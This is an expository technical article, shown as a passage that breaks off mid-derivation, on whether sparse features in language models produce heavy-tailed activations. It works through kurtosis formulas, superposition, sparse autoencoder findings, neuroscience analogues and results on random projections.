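# Feature sparsity and the non-Gaussian activations of language models

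## The claim and the terms it uses

Feature sparsity is the idea that most of the properties a language model represents, called its features, are absent from most text. For example, a model may have an internal quantity that tracks references to Martin Luther King. That quantity should be close to zero on almost every word and large on a few. Interpretability researchers, who study what neural networks compute internally, commonly expect many features to behave this way. If they do, their values should have a heavy-tailed distribution rather than a Gaussian one (a bell curve). Most values would be close to zero, and a few would be much larger than expected from a Gaussian with the same spread.

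The claim appears in this form in a side remark in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, a 2023 paper by Elhage, Lasenby and Olah of the AI company Anthropic. They used kurtosis to test whether the individual coordinates of a model's activations are special. Kurtosis measures how heavy the tails of a distribution are, and equals 3 for a Gaussian. They argue that a kurtosis above 3 implies special coordinates, or a "privileged basis". A kurtosis of 3 need not imply their absence, since the same value could arise "if the activations of features themselves were Gaussian". They discount that case because "we often have the intuition that many features are sparse", and sparse features would not be Gaussian. They neither derive nor measure this, and had little need to for a test of coordinates. As a statement about language models, though, the remark combines several steps that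 rest on quite different kinds of evidence.

### Tokens, activations and the residual stream

A language model processes text in tokens, which are words or fragments of words. For each token, it computes many numbers, called activations. An activation vector is a set of these numbers in a fixed order, and each entry is called a coordinate.

Nearly all the models in question are transformers, stacks of layers with two parts each. An attention module moves information between tokens, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP) transforms the vector of each token separately. Both parts take their input from the residual stream and add their output back to it. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, described this vector as simply the sum of the token's original embedding (the vector the model starts from) and the outputs of all the previous layers:

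stream after layer ℓ = embedding + Σ (attention output of layer k + MLP output of layer k), for k from 1 to ℓ.

The residual stream has hundreds of coordinates in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones. Inside the MLP, a matrix first turns the residual-stream vector into a longer one, typically four times as long, and a nonlinear function then acts on each entry separately. Each entry of the longer vector is a neuron, and its value before the nonlinear function is its pre-activation. The simplest such function, the ReLU, replaces negative numbers with zero.

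### Directions and features

Projecting a vector onto any direction gives a number, the vector's activation along that direction. For example, the activation of the vector (3, 4) along the direction (0.6, 0.8) is 3 × 0.6 + 4 × 0.8 = 5. A coordinate is a vector's activation along one of the axes.

Whether the axes mean anything depends on the part of the model. In theory, those of the residual stream should not, because one could rotate the whole stream, along with every matrix that interacts with it, and the model would behave exactly as before. The axes of neurons should mean something, because the nonlinear function acts on each neuron separately and a rotation would change the output. De Varda, D'Elia and colleagues (2026), in *Partially canonical axes in large language model representations*, matched each unit of one model to its best-correlated unit in another. The matched units had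 an average correlation of 0.27 along the models' own axes and 0.25 after a random rotation. The gap was small but appeared in all 12 pairs of models. This suggests that the axes of language models are not quite arbitrary, though they are much less well aligned than they would be under the best rotation.

"Feature" is harder to pin down. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, considered counting any function of the input as a feature, or any property that a human could understand. For working purposes they preferred properties to which a sufficiently large network would reliably devote a neuron, and they admitted that this is slightly circular. What most researchers add to any such definition is geometry: a feature corresponds to a direction. Deng, Tao and Benton (2023), in *Measuring Feature Sparsity in Language Models*, write the assumption as

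x ≈ α₁f₁ + α₂f₂ + … + αₖfₖ,

where x is the activation vector for some input, f₁ to fₖ are fixed vectors for the k features present in that input, and the coefficients α, which are never negative, give the strength of each.

A vector with d coordinates has room for only d mutually perpendicular directions, but the number of nearly perpendicular directions it has room for grows exponentially with d. A model could use these to represent more features than it has dimensions, which is called superposition. Because the directions are not exactly perpendicular, activity in one feature interferes slightly with others. Sparsity reduces this problem because features with overlapping directions are rarely active together. In a toy experiment by Elhage and colleagues, a small network had to represent five features in two dimensions. When all five were always active, it kept only the two most important.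 When each feature was zero 80% of the time, it kept four, arranged in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it kept all five, arranged as a pentagon.

In their survey of the field, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) still treat superposition in large language models as a hypothesis. They point out that neurons can respond to several unrelated concepts even in networks with enough neurons for each feature to have its own.

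"Sparse" has two uses that are easy to confuse. A single feature is sparse if its firing rate p, the fraction of tokens on which it is active, is low. An activation vector is a sparse combination of features if few of them are active on that token, which is how Deng and colleagues state the hypothesis (k much smaller than d). The average number of active features per token is the sum of all the firing rates, so many features can add together in one vector even when each is very sparse. For example, a model with 100,000 features, each active on one token in a thousand, would have an average of 100 active per token. Neither kind of sparsity implies that most of the vector's coordinates are zero, because each active feature generally contributes a little to all of them.

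### The Gaussian, and how to measure a departure from it

The sum of many independent contributions is approximately Gaussian when none of them dominates. For example, a single die shows each number equally often, but the total of fifty dice closely follows a bell curve. The central limit theorem makes this precise, and it holds even when the contributions themselves are far from Gaussian. A coordinate of the residual stream is a sum of contributions from layers and, if features are directions, also a sum of contributions from features, so a Gaussian is the natural distribution to compare it with.

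The mean μ and the variance σ² (the average squared distance from the mean) fix a Gaussian completely, so departures from it show up in higher powers. Skewness is the average of ((X − μ)/σ)³, where X is the quantity of interest and σ, the square root of the variance, is its standard deviation. It is zero for any symmetric distribution whose third moment exists, and positive when the extreme values lie mostly on the right, as they would for a feature that is usually zero and sometimes large. Kurtosis uses the fourth power:

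kurtosis = average of ((X − μ)/σ)⁴.

A value one standard deviation from the mean contributes 1 to this average, and a value ten standard deviations away contributes 10,000. Rare extremes therefore dominate it, and the shape of the central peak hardly matters. Some standard distributions give a sense of the scale:

| Distribution | Kurtosis | Chance of a value more than 6σ from the mean |
|---|---|---|
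| Gaussian | 3 | 1 in 500 million |
| Logistic | 4.2 | 1 in 27,000 |
| Laplace | 6 | 1 in 4,800 |
| Student-t, 5 degrees of freedom | 9 | 1 in 1,700 |

Many papers subtract 3 from the kurtosis and report "excess kurtosis", so that a Gaussian scores zero. *Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space* (2026) does this, but the 2023 remark uses plain kurtosis. In work on activations, "heavy-tailed" often means only that the kurtosis is above 3. Probability theorists usually reserve the term for tails that decay more slowly than any exponential, which would exclude the logistic and Laplace distributions. A kurtosis of exactly 3 does not prove that a distribution is Gaussian, since a variable that takes only two values can have it.

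### Three distributions from the same activations

A kurtosis belongs to a particular collection of numbers, and activations offer more than one. Suppose a model with four coordinates processes four tokens (the values are invented):

| Token | Coordinate 1 | Coordinate 2 | Coordinate 3 | Coordinate 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The | 0.2 | −0.5 | 0.1 | 9.0 |
| trumpet | 0.1 | 0.6 | 6.2 | 9.2 |
| fell | −0.3 | 0.4 | 0.0 | 8.7 |
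| silent | 0.4 | −0.2 | −0.1 | 8.9 |

Each column shows an across-token distribution, the values that one coordinate takes on many tokens. Neurons and directions have across-token distributions too. Each row shows the across-coordinate distribution of a single token. All sixteen numbers together form the pooled distribution. Four numbers are too few for a useful kurtosis, since the kurtosis of four numbers cannot exceed 2⅓, so the reader has to imagine the same pattern continued over thousands of columns and millions of rows.

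Coordinate 3 behaves like a sparse feature for musical instruments, and its across-token distribution would be heavy-tailed. Coordinate 4 is large on every token, so its across-token distribution is an ordinary narrow cluster around 9, but it puts an extreme value into every row. In a vector of 1,280 coordinates, one large entry among otherwise equal ones gives an across-coordinate kurtosis of 1,278, even without a sparse feature. Pooling can also create heavy tails. If half the coordinates are Gaussian with standard deviation 1 and the other half Gaussian with standard deviation 10, all with mean zero, the pooled kurtosis is about 5.9, although each column has a kurtosis of 3.

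The 2023 remark concerns rows. Elhage and colleagues treat the coordinates of one token's vector as independent samples from some distribution, compute their kurtosis, and average the result over many tokens. Their reason for expecting 3 runs as follows. If the basis is not privileged, each feature should point in a random direction. A standard way to generate a random direction is to draw every coordinate independently from the same Gaussian and then rescale the vector to length one, so the coordinates of any one feature's direction look like Gaussian samples. The activation vector of a token is a sum of such directions, each multiplied by the strength of its feature on that token. Multiplying Gaussian samples by a constant leaves them Gaussian, and so does adding independent ones together. The coordinates of the sum should therefore have a kurtosis of 3. (In the model they tested the kurtosis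 was far above that, and it fell to almost exactly 3 after a random rotation.)

This derivation does not depend on how sparse the features are. For a given token the feature strengths are fixed, and only the directions are random, so even a token with a single active feature would have coordinates that look Gaussian. Sparsity matters only in the opposite case, where features line up with the coordinates and the row for a token is a list of feature strengths. If those strengths behaved like draws from one Gaussian, the row would have a kurtosis of 3 and the test would miss a privileged basis. If the features are sparse, a few entries are large and the rest are near zero, so the test detects the privileged basis. The remark about sparsity is meant to suggest that such a miss is unlikely.

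A feature's sparsity, on the other hand, is a property of a column. Its firing rate is the fraction of tokens on which it fires, and whether its activations are Gaussian is a question about their distribution across tokens. Row and column statistics agree in one idealised case, where features coincide with coordinates, fire independently, and share the same firing rate and typical strength. Otherwise, a kurtosis computed along rows can be a poor guide to the distribution down the columns.

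### The argument in four premises

Applied to the activations of a language model, the inference from sparsity to heavy tails has four premises:

1. Features are directions in activation space, and the strength of a feature is the activation along its direction.
2. Many features have low firing rates.
3. A low firing rate makes the across-token distribution of a feature heavy-tailed.
4. The heavy tail survives in whatever researchers actually measure, be it a coordinate, a neuron or a direction found by some method.

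The idea that features are directions has a weak version, in which some concepts have linear representations, and a strong version, in which all do. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) lists support for the weak version, including the success of simple linear classifiers at reading concepts from activations. Barez and colleagues cite considerable evidence against the strong version, such as features that spread over several interacting subspaces, and call linearity a useful approximation that holds in some settings. The weak version is enough for the argument about tails, which concerns many features rather than all of them.

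The claim that many features rarely fire is empirical, and the usual argument for it relies on facts about the world rather than measurements of a model. Elhage and colleagues observe in their work on superposition that most positions in an image contain no dog head and most tokens are not part of a clause about music. This argument is persuasive for specific topics, but less so for properties such as the language of a document or the grammatical role of a word, which apply to a large share of tokens and are also useful for a model to represent. Evidence from inside models is hard to use here because sparse autoencoders, the networks researchers most often train to find features, already assume sparsity.

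A low firing rate mathematically implies a heavy tail only under some assumption about how strongly a feature fires when it does. In their synthetic data, Elhage and colleagues set each feature to zero with a fixed probability and otherwise drew its value uniformly between 0 and 1. They call the uniform choice arbitrary, and a note in the web version adds that an exponential or power-law distribution would also be natural. Either alternative would put more weight in the tail.

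The argument is most vulnerable in assuming that the tail survives. Researchers seldom know a feature's exact direction. A coordinate of the residual stream mixes contributions from many features, and sums of many independent contributions tend towards a Gaussian however each one is distributed. Deng and colleagues saw this in synthetic data that they had built to be sparse. When the features far outnumbered the dimensions, their measures of sparsity could deteriorate because the data began to look approximately Gaussian. Sparsity lets a model pack in many features, but the packing can hide the statistical signs of sparsity, so a coordinate that looks Gaussian is weak evidence against sparse features.

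The four premises do not imply the converse, that heavy tails reveal sparse features, because sparse features may not be the only cause of heavy tails. The coordinate stuck near 9 makes every row heavy-tailed, although its own column is unremarkable. Mixing coordinates with different variances makes the pooled histogram heavy-tailed even without rare events. A single column can also be heavy-tailed without sparsity. If a direction's activation is Gaussian within each document but its spread differs between documents, its kurtosis over a large corpus will be above 3, even if the direction is never inactive.

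## Why a sparse feature has a heavy-tailed distribution

Suppose a feature is active on a fraction p of tokens. Its activation on a random token is then

X = B × A,

where B equals 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise, and A is the feature's amplitude, its strength when it fires. *SynthSAEBench* (2026), a benchmark that tests sparse autoencoders on artificial data, generates features in this way. Each has its own firing probability, and its amplitude is a draw from a Gaussian with any negative value replaced by zero.

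The kurtosis is simplest to derive when the amplitude has mean zero, because X then has mean zero as well. The silent tokens add nothing to the average of X² or of X⁴, so each is p times the corresponding average for A. Writing E for an average,

kurtosis of X = p E[A⁴] / (p E[A²])² = (kurtosis of A) / p.

The kurtosis of a sparse feature is inversely proportional to its firing rate p, because p appears once in the numerator and squared in the denominator. The silent tokens shrink the standard deviation, so the active tokens lie more standard deviations from the mean. With a Gaussian amplitude and p = 0.01, the kurtosis is 3/0.01 = 300.

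Most models of superposition use features that are never negative, and for these the mean is no longer zero. The simplest is a pure on/off feature, which has the same strength a whenever it is active. At p = 0.01 its mean is 0.01a and its standard deviation is about 0.0995a, so an active token lies 9.95 standard deviations above the mean. The fourth power of 9.95 is about 9,800, and 1% of tokens contribute it, which gives a kurtosis of 98. The other 99% lie a tenth of a standard deviation below the mean and contribute almost nothing. For any firing rate,

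kurtosis = 1/(p(1 − p)) − 3

skewness = (1 − 2p)/√(p(1 − p)).

The skewness at p = 0.01 is about 9.8. Neither formula contains a, since a change of strength only changes the units.

Variation in the amplitude raises the kurtosis further. If the amplitude is exponential, so that weak firings are common and strong ones progressively rarer, the kurtosis is close to 6/p when p is small, or about 600 at p = 0.01. The kurtosis of X for four kinds of amplitude is:

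| Amplitude when active | p = 50% | p = 20% | p = 10% | p = 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant (on/off) | 1 | 3.3 | 8.1 | 98 |
| Uniform from zero to a maximum | 2.4 | 7.4 | 16 | 178 |
| Gaussian with mean zero | 6 | 15 | 30 | 300 |
| Exponential | 13 | 30 | 60 | 600 |

The uniform row describes the synthetic features in Elhage and colleagues' toy experiments on superposition. The features in *SynthSAEBench* can have almost any value in the last column. They behave like the constant row if the Gaussian's mean is much larger than its spread, and like the exponential row if its mean is zero. By default, the benchmark makes firing rates follow a power law because the frequencies of concepts in natural data do. If real features are similar, they have no typical kurtosis, because one that fires a thousand times less often than another would have a kurtosis about a thousand times higher.

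### How rare a feature has to be

The kurtosis of an on/off feature is below 3 when p(1 − p) exceeds 1/6, or when the firing rate is between about 21% and 79%. At 50% it reaches 1, the lowest kurtosis any distribution can have. For example, if a third of a corpus is source code, an on/off feature for code has a kurtosis of 1.5 and lighter tails than a Gaussian. Sparsity therefore guarantees a heavy tail only if "sparse" means firing on fewer than about one token in five.

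A feature whose amplitude varies can stay heavy-tailed at higher firing rates than an on/off feature. If the amplitude is uniformly distributed, the kurtosis stays above 3 up to a firing rate of about 41%. If it is exponentially distributed, the kurtosis never falls below 9, even for a feature that is always active. At any firing rate below one half, the constant amplitude of an on/off feature gives the lowest possible kurtosis.

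To see why, rescale the activation so that its mean is 0 and its variance is 1, and let c be the value that the silent tokens now have. They account for (1 − p)c² of the variance, and the active tokens account for the rest. For a given average square, the average fourth power is lowest when all the values are equally far from the mean. The kurtosis is therefore at least

(1 − p)c⁴ + (1 − (1 − p)c²)²/p.

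When p is below one half, this bound falls as c² grows. c² is largest when every firing has the same strength, where it equals p/(1 − p). Substituting this value into the bound gives the on/off formula.

A feature that is exactly zero on at least 79% of tokens thus has a kurtosis above 3, whatever its values on the rest. If "heavy-tailed" means a kurtosis above 3, premise 3 needs no assumption about the feature's amplitude, which only affects how far above 3 the kurtosis is. The premise does require the feature to be exactly zero when it is inactive. Along a direction in a real model, interference from other features replaces these zeros with small values, which lowers the kurtosis.

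The on/off formula for kurtosis is symmetric in p and 1 − p. A feature that is active on 99% of tokens has the same kurtosis of 98 as one that is active on 1%, but its skewness is −9.8 because it is rarely inactive. High kurtosis shows that something rare happens along a direction, and the sign of the skewness helps show which state is rare.

Measuring a feature's kurtosis also requires a sample in which the feature fires. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) trained a sparse autoencoder with 4,096 latents on the MLP of a one-layer transformer. Of these latents, 292 fired on fewer than one token in a million. A sample of 100,000 tokens has less than a 10% chance of including any token on which a given one of them fires. Small samples are therefore most likely to miss the high kurtosis of the rarest features, whose true kurtosis is the highest.

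### Sparse, heavy-tailed and non-Gaussian

A Gaussian variable has zero probability of being exactly zero, so a feature that is inactive on any positive fraction of tokens cannot be Gaussian. The remark by Elhage and colleagues about sparse features requires more than non-Gaussianity, because their test measures only kurtosis. For example, an on/off feature that fires on about 21% of tokens is not Gaussian, but its kurtosis is 3, the same as a Gaussian's.

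A feature can be non-Gaussian without being heavy-tailed, as the on/off feature at 50% shows, and a variable can be heavy-tailed without being sparse. The Laplace distribution and the Student-t distribution with 5 degrees of freedom are both heavy-tailed, but only about 13% of Laplace values and 10% of Student-t values lie within a tenth of a standard deviation of zero, compared with 8% for a Gaussian. A direction that followed either of these heavy-tailed distributions would have a sizeable activation on most tokens.

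In the stricter sense of slow decay, sparsity has no effect on the tail at all. For any positive x,

P(X > x) = p × P(A > x).

If a feature fires with probability p, its tail probabilities are p times what they would be if it were always active. How fast the tail decays depends only on the distribution of the feature's amplitude when it fires, so an exponential amplitude gives an exponential tail at any p. An on/off feature, which has only one active value, has no tail beyond that value, however large its kurtosis.

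For the same reason, the firing rate cannot be inferred from kurtosis unless the amplitude distribution is known. A kurtosis of 98 could come from an on/off feature active on 1% of tokens, a feature with a zero-mean Gaussian amplitude active on 3%, or one with an exponential amplitude active on 6%. In their encyclopedia article *Sparse coding*, Foldiak and Endres (2008) doubted whether kurtosis is a sensible measure of sparseness for neural responses that cannot be negative. It is a reasonable measure for purely on/off responses, where it depends only on p, but for graded responses it also depends on how much the strength of the response varies.

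### One feature over many tokens, many features on one token

Neuroscientists used kurtosis to study sparseness long before anyone applied it to transformers. In *What Is the Goal of Sensory Coding?*, Field (1994) proposed high kurtosis as the sign of a sparse code in the visual system. Field found that model cells' responses to 55 photographs of natural scenes had the highest kurtosis when the cells' bandwidths matched those measured in the mammalian visual cortex.

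In neuroscience, lifetime sparseness is the sparsity of one unit over many inputs, and population sparseness is the sparsity of all the units on one input. In a table with tokens as rows and features as columns, lifetime sparseness is the sparsity of a column and population sparseness is the sparsity of a row.

Foldiak and Endres point out that for on/off units, the average firing rate of the features equals the average fraction of features active on a token. Both are the number of active entries in the table of tokens and features, divided by the table's size. But this average doesn't determine how the active entries are arranged. Their counterexample is a code in which all the units are perfectly correlated. If a model has 1,000 on/off features that all fire on the same 1% of tokens, each feature has a kurtosis of 98 and so is sparse over its lifetime. Yet no token has just a few features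 active, because each has either none or all 1,000.

A language model more plausibly has a few common features and many rare ones. Suppose that ten of the 1,000 features are active on half of all tokens, and the other 990 on one token in a thousand. An average token then has about six active features out of 1,000, which is a very sparse combination. But five of those six come from the ten common features, each of which has a kurtosis of 1. Deng and colleagues' hypothesis that each activation vector combines only a few features could therefore be true of a model whose most frequently active features are not heavy-tailed.

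The difference matters when interpreting recordings from animals. In *Pseudosparse neural coding in the visual system of primates*, Lehky, Tanaka and Sereno (2021) simulated 100 neurons responding to 10,000 stimuli. In one version, each stimulus activated a different random set of neurons. In the other, every stimulus produced the same pattern, so no neuron's response ever changed. The excess kurtosis across the population was 1.705 in both. They then compared a population's responses to different stimuli in recordings from several areas of the monkey cortex. The average correlations ranged from 0.59 to 0.98, whereas a truly sparse code should give about zero. Much of the apparent sparseness of such populations could therefore come from neurons that respond strongly to every stimulus, like the coordinate that stays near 9 in the earlier table.

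Differences in scale between units have a similar effect. In *Statistics of visual responses in primate inferotemporal cortex to object stimuli*, Lehky, Kiani and colleagues (2011) recorded 674 neurons while monkeys viewed 806 photographs of objects. They computed the kurtosis of the responses across neurons for each image and across images for each neuron. Kurtosis was higher across neurons, mainly because the neurons differed in how widely their responses varied. The responses of individual neurons had very light tails. *Large-scale two-photon imaging revealed super-sparse population codes in the V1 superficial layer* found that the two kinds of sparseness were comparable in the primary visual cortex, so whether they agree depends on the population of neurons.

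### What the amplitudes look like

The clearest early measurement of a feature's amplitude comes from a vision model. In *Curve Detectors*, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) studied neurons in the image classifier InceptionV1 that respond to curves of a particular orientation. One neuron they examined in detail on ImageNet photographs fired in 11% of cases, usually very weakly. The histogram of its positive values was close to a straight line when plotted with a logarithmic vertical axis, which indicates an exponential distribution.

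An exactly exponential amplitude at that firing rate would give a kurtosis of about 55, compared with 7 for an on/off neuron. Roughly half of the 55 would come from the strongest 1% of firings, where the neuron's meaning is also clearest. When one of the researchers labelled more than 800 images by hand, the strong activations were reliably curves, while the weak ones included flat or broken curves and images in which the labeller saw no curve. The researchers argued that a plain histogram understates the importance of the strong cases, so they weighted each activation by its size. By that measure, curves and imperfect curves accounted for 55% of the neuron's output, although they were a small fraction of the images. Kurtosis gives strong activations much more weight still, because it uses the fourth power of each activation's distance from the mean.

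The neuron's activations were sparse partly because of the ReLU, which replaced every negative pre-activation with zero. The pre-activations had a mean of about −200 and varied widely below zero. Thresholding can make almost any variable sparse. For example, if a Gaussian pre-activation exceeds zero 11% of the time, its kurtosis is 3 before the ReLU and about 35 after it. Zeros and a high kurtosis in the output are therefore weak evidence that the input was non-Gaussian. The straight line on the logarithmic plot is better evidence, because a Gaussian tail would curve downwards there.

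The same caution applies to sparse autoencoders, whose encoders usually end in a ReLU or a stricter threshold. One of the latents that Bricken and colleagues examined responds to Arabic script, which made up 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which the latent was active. The latent was therefore active on at most about 0.16% of tokens, which means its kurtosis was at least 620. However, training penalized the total activation of the latents, which pushed this one towards sparsity. The penalty does not explain why stronger activations corresponded more closely to Arabic script, which made up 25% of the tokens on which the latent was barely active and 98% of those with an activation above 5. A latent in a second transformer, trained from a different random start, had activations that correlated with this latent's at 0.91.

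The weak activations are harder to interpret. Bricken and colleagues suggest that a learned direction may lie at a slight angle to the true one, so that other properties of the text also activate it weakly. If so, a latent's histogram combines the true feature's amplitudes with small errors near zero. These errors can greatly raise the apparent firing rate while hardly affecting the average fourth power of the activations.

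*Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024) describes a possible example in autoencoders trained on the small language model GPT-2. One latent marks the first token of a text but is active on about 30% of tokens. Its value at the first token is large, most often between 14.6 and 14.8. Its values elsewhere are much smaller and have no apparent meaning, and the researchers conjecture that they are interference. The latent's firing rate is about 30% if every nonzero value counts, but one token per text if only the large values count.

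*Finding Manifolds With Bilinear Autoencoders* (2025) includes a newer histogram, from an autoencoder trained without a sparsity penalty. It plots 128,000 activations of a latent that responds to possessive pronouns such as "their" and "her". Of these activations, 99% had a magnitude below 0.00002, and the histograms for other latents had roughly the same shape. A sparse feature should look like this, but the method itself favours heavy tails, because a bilinear latent is built from products of linear projections and even the product of two independent Gaussians has a kurtosis of 9.

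### On/off or graded

A smooth histogram of a feature's firing strengths doesn't establish whether the strength carries information. The variation could be noise around a feature that is either present or absent. One way to test this is to remove the variation and see how the model's performance changes.

Quirke, Shabalin and Belrose (2025), in *Binary Sparse Coding for Interpretability*, trained transcoders, which are networks similar to sparse autoencoders that predict an MLP's output from its input. They trained some in the usual way and forced every activation in others to be 0 or 1. Inserting the binary versions into the language model SmolLM2-135M worsened its predictions more than inserting the ordinary ones. The binary features were easier to interpret on average, but weighting each feature by how often it fired removed this advantage. Some binary features fired on more than half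 of all tokens and had no clear meaning, whereas no feature in the ordinary transcoder used for comparison fired on more than 10%. The researchers hypothesize that the binary transcoder moved information it would normally store in weak activations into these very frequent features.

This is evidence that activation strengths carry information the model uses, though some of that information may belong to other features that share the same latent. It also shows how much a feature's firing rate can depend on the method. Forcing features to be on/off did not make all of them rare, and an on/off feature that fires on half of all tokens has the lowest possible kurtosis.

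*Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) tried a similar replacement in models trained to have few connections, using a step function to reduce each unit to two values. Two values did not seem to suit some of the units that the researchers understood. One unit had three levels, for text outside a list, inside a list and inside a nested list. The values of others grew steadily through the text, which helped the model pay more attention to recent tokens.

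GPT-2 also has features of this last kind. The most frequently active latent in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* is active on about 40% of tokens and becomes stronger towards the end of the context. If its strength rose linearly over the last 40% of positions, its amplitude would be uniform and its kurtosis would be about 3.1. Kurtosis alone would barely distinguish this feature from a Gaussian, even though position in a text is a useful and easily understood property. *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (2025) finds more generally that frequently active latents often reflect something meaningful in the model.

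## What happens when many sparse features are added together

A feature with a Gaussian amplitude that is active on 1% of tokens has a kurtosis of 300 by itself, but a coordinate or any other measured direction usually combines many features. If features are directions, the activation there is a weighted sum,

S = w₁X₁ + w₂X₂ + … + w_N X_N,

where Xᵢ is the activation of feature i and wᵢ is the overlap between that feature's direction and the measured one. The heavy tail survives in S only if a few features account for much of its variance, or if many features tend to fire together.

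### Each feature's share of the variance

For independent features, the kurtosis of the sum follows exactly from the kurtosis of the parts. Take two independent variables Y and Z with mean zero. Then

E[(Y + Z)⁴] = E[Y⁴] + 6 E[Y²] E[Z²] + E[Z⁴],

because every term with an odd power averages to zero. A Gaussian with the same variance has a fourth moment of 3(E[Y²] + E[Z²])², which also contains the term 6 E[Y²] E[Z²]. Subtracting one from the other cancels this term, so the amount by which the fourth moment exceeds its Gaussian value adds up across the variables. Dividing by the squared variance of the sum gives, for any number of independent features,

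excess kurtosis of S = s₁²κ₁ + s₂²κ₂ + … + s_N²κ_N,

where κᵢ is the excess kurtosis of feature i and sᵢ is its share of the variance of S.

A feature's contribution to a direction's excess kurtosis is proportional to the square of its share of the variance, so it falls quickly as that share shrinks. A feature with a kurtosis of 300 has an excess of 297. If it accounts for half of a direction's variance and the rest is Gaussian, the direction has an excess of 74. If it accounts for 10%, the excess is about 3, the same as for a Laplace distribution. At 1%, the excess is 0.03, which is too small to reveal the feature in practice.

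Summing dilutes the kurtosis of very rare features most, because a feature's variance shrinks with its firing rate. Suppose that an on/off feature raises the activation by ten standard deviations of a Gaussian background whenever it fires. If it fires with a small probability p, it adds about p × 10⁴ to the excess kurtosis. That is about 1 if the feature fires on one token in ten thousand, but only 0.01 if it fires on one in a million. The rarer feature has the smaller effect even though its own kurtosis is higher. Each firing would still stand out among the largest values, since a Gaussian almost never produces a value ten standard deviations from its mean.

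### The number of features active at once

Now suppose that all N features have the same firing rate and strength, and that S weights them equally. Each has a share of 1/N, so the excess kurtosis of the sum is κ/N. For Gaussian amplitudes κ is 3/p − 3, and when p is small this gives

excess kurtosis of S ≈ 3/(Np) = 3/(mean number of active features).

With 3,000 features, each active on 1% of tokens, an average of 30 are active at once and their sum has an excess kurtosis of about 0.1. With 300,000 features, each active on 0.01% of tokens, both figures are the same, although each feature now has a kurtosis of 30,000.

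The features need not all be equally rare. If they have the same typical strength when active, each feature's share of the variance is proportional to its firing rate, and its excess kurtosis is roughly inversely proportional to that rate. To get the excess kurtosis of the sum, multiply each feature's excess kurtosis by its squared share of the variance and add the results. This gives about 3 divided by the mean number of active features, whatever the mixture of rates, provided all are low. A power law of firing rates, like the one in *SynthSAEBench*, therefore makes little difference to the sum's excess kurtosis.

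Along a randomly chosen direction the weights are unequal. They behave like draws from a Gaussian, whose average fourth power is three times its squared variance, so the sum of the squared shares is about 3/N instead of 1/N. The excess kurtosis is therefore three times as large. For 3,000 features that are each active on 1% of tokens, the kurtosis is:

| Amplitude when active | One feature alone | Sum with equal weights | Random direction |
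|---|---|---|---|
| Constant (on/off) | 98 | 3.03 | 3.10 |
| Uniform from zero to a maximum | 178 | 3.06 | 3.18 |
| Gaussian with mean zero | 300 | 3.10 | 3.30 |
| Exponential | 600 | 3.20 | 3.60 |

Most of these sums look Gaussian in a histogram, so a Gaussian-looking histogram does not refute sparsity. In a footnote to their work on superposition, Elhage and colleagues mention that adding sparse variables has this effect.

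A statistical test can detect smaller departures from a Gaussian distribution than the eye can. The standard error of the kurtosis of n independent Gaussian values is about √(24/n), or 0.005 for a million values, so an excess kurtosis of 0.1 would be easy to detect. It would be hard to interpret, though, because modest differences in spread between documents could also produce it.

### Why most directions look Gaussian

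The argument so far assumes that activations are sums of independent features. A theorem in statistics reaches a similar conclusion from weaker assumptions. Diaconis and Freedman (1984), in *Asymptotics of Graphical Projection Pursuit*, proved that under suitable conditions most projections of high-dimensional data are approximately Gaussian. Let x and x′ be two data vectors with q coordinates, drawn independently from the data. The conditions are that, as q grows,

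‖x‖²/q → σ² and x·x′/q → 0,

where σ² is a constant. In words, nearly all the vectors must have nearly the same length, and nearly all pairs of them must be nearly perpendicular. Along most directions, the data then approximately follow a Gaussian with variance σ².

A fixed vector's projection onto a random direction is approximately Gaussian, with variance proportional to the vector's squared length. If all the vectors have the same length, their projections follow the same Gaussian. If the vectors are also nearly perpendicular to each other, their projections onto one random direction behave like independent draws from that Gaussian, so a histogram of the projections approximates it. This argument applies whether or not the data are sparse.

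Dümbgen and Zerial (2011), in *On Low-Dimensional Projections of High-Dimensional Distributions*, showed that these conditions are necessary as well as sufficient. They also described what happens when the vectors are nearly perpendicular but vary in length. Most projections then follow a mixture of Gaussians, with a different variance for each length. The kurtosis of such a mixture is

3 × (1 + variance of ‖x‖² / (mean of ‖x‖²)²).

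For example, if the standard deviation of the vectors' squared length is half its mean, the kurtosis along a typical direction is 3.75. A heavy tail along a random direction may therefore show only that some tokens have longer vectors than others.

Dümbgen and Zerial give the example of a sparse code in which each of the q coordinates is either zero or √q, and an average of λ coordinates are nonzero. As q grows, the distribution of its projection onto a random direction approaches a mixture of Gaussians whose variance follows a Poisson distribution with mean λ. The kurtosis of this mixture is 3 + 3/λ, which is 6 when one coordinate is nonzero on average and 3.1 when 30 are. This matches the on/off row of the table. Dümbgen and Zerial warn against concluding that a whole dataset is Gaussian because several projections look normal.

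The theorem allows exceptions, which can include the directions of the features, but a random direction is unlikely to lie close to any given feature's direction. In 1,000 dimensions, the squared overlap between the two is typically about 0.001, and the probability that it exceeds 0.1 is less than one in 10²¹. The original result describes a limit as the dimension grows, but *Quantitative asymptotics of graphical projection pursuit* (2008) gives versions for a fixed number of points and dimensions.

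### When the heavy tail survives

A sum does not become Gaussian if a few terms dominate it. If a feature with an excess kurtosis of 297 contributes 6% of a direction's variance, it raises the direction's kurtosis from 3 to about 4. If it contributes 30%, it raises the kurtosis to about 30. A dominant coordinate can also break the conditions of Diaconis and Freedman's theorem. Dümbgen and Zerial show that for independent coordinates, the largest variance must become negligible compared with the total. A residual stream in which one coordinate varies far more than the others would not meet this condition, and even projections onto random directions would partly reflect that coordinate's distribution.

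Correlated features are a more general problem for the central limit theorem. Let K be the number of features active on a token, and suppose that their amplitudes are independent Gaussians with mean zero and equal weights. For a given K, the sum is Gaussian with a variance proportional to K. Over all tokens its excess kurtosis is therefore

3 × variance of K / (mean of K)².

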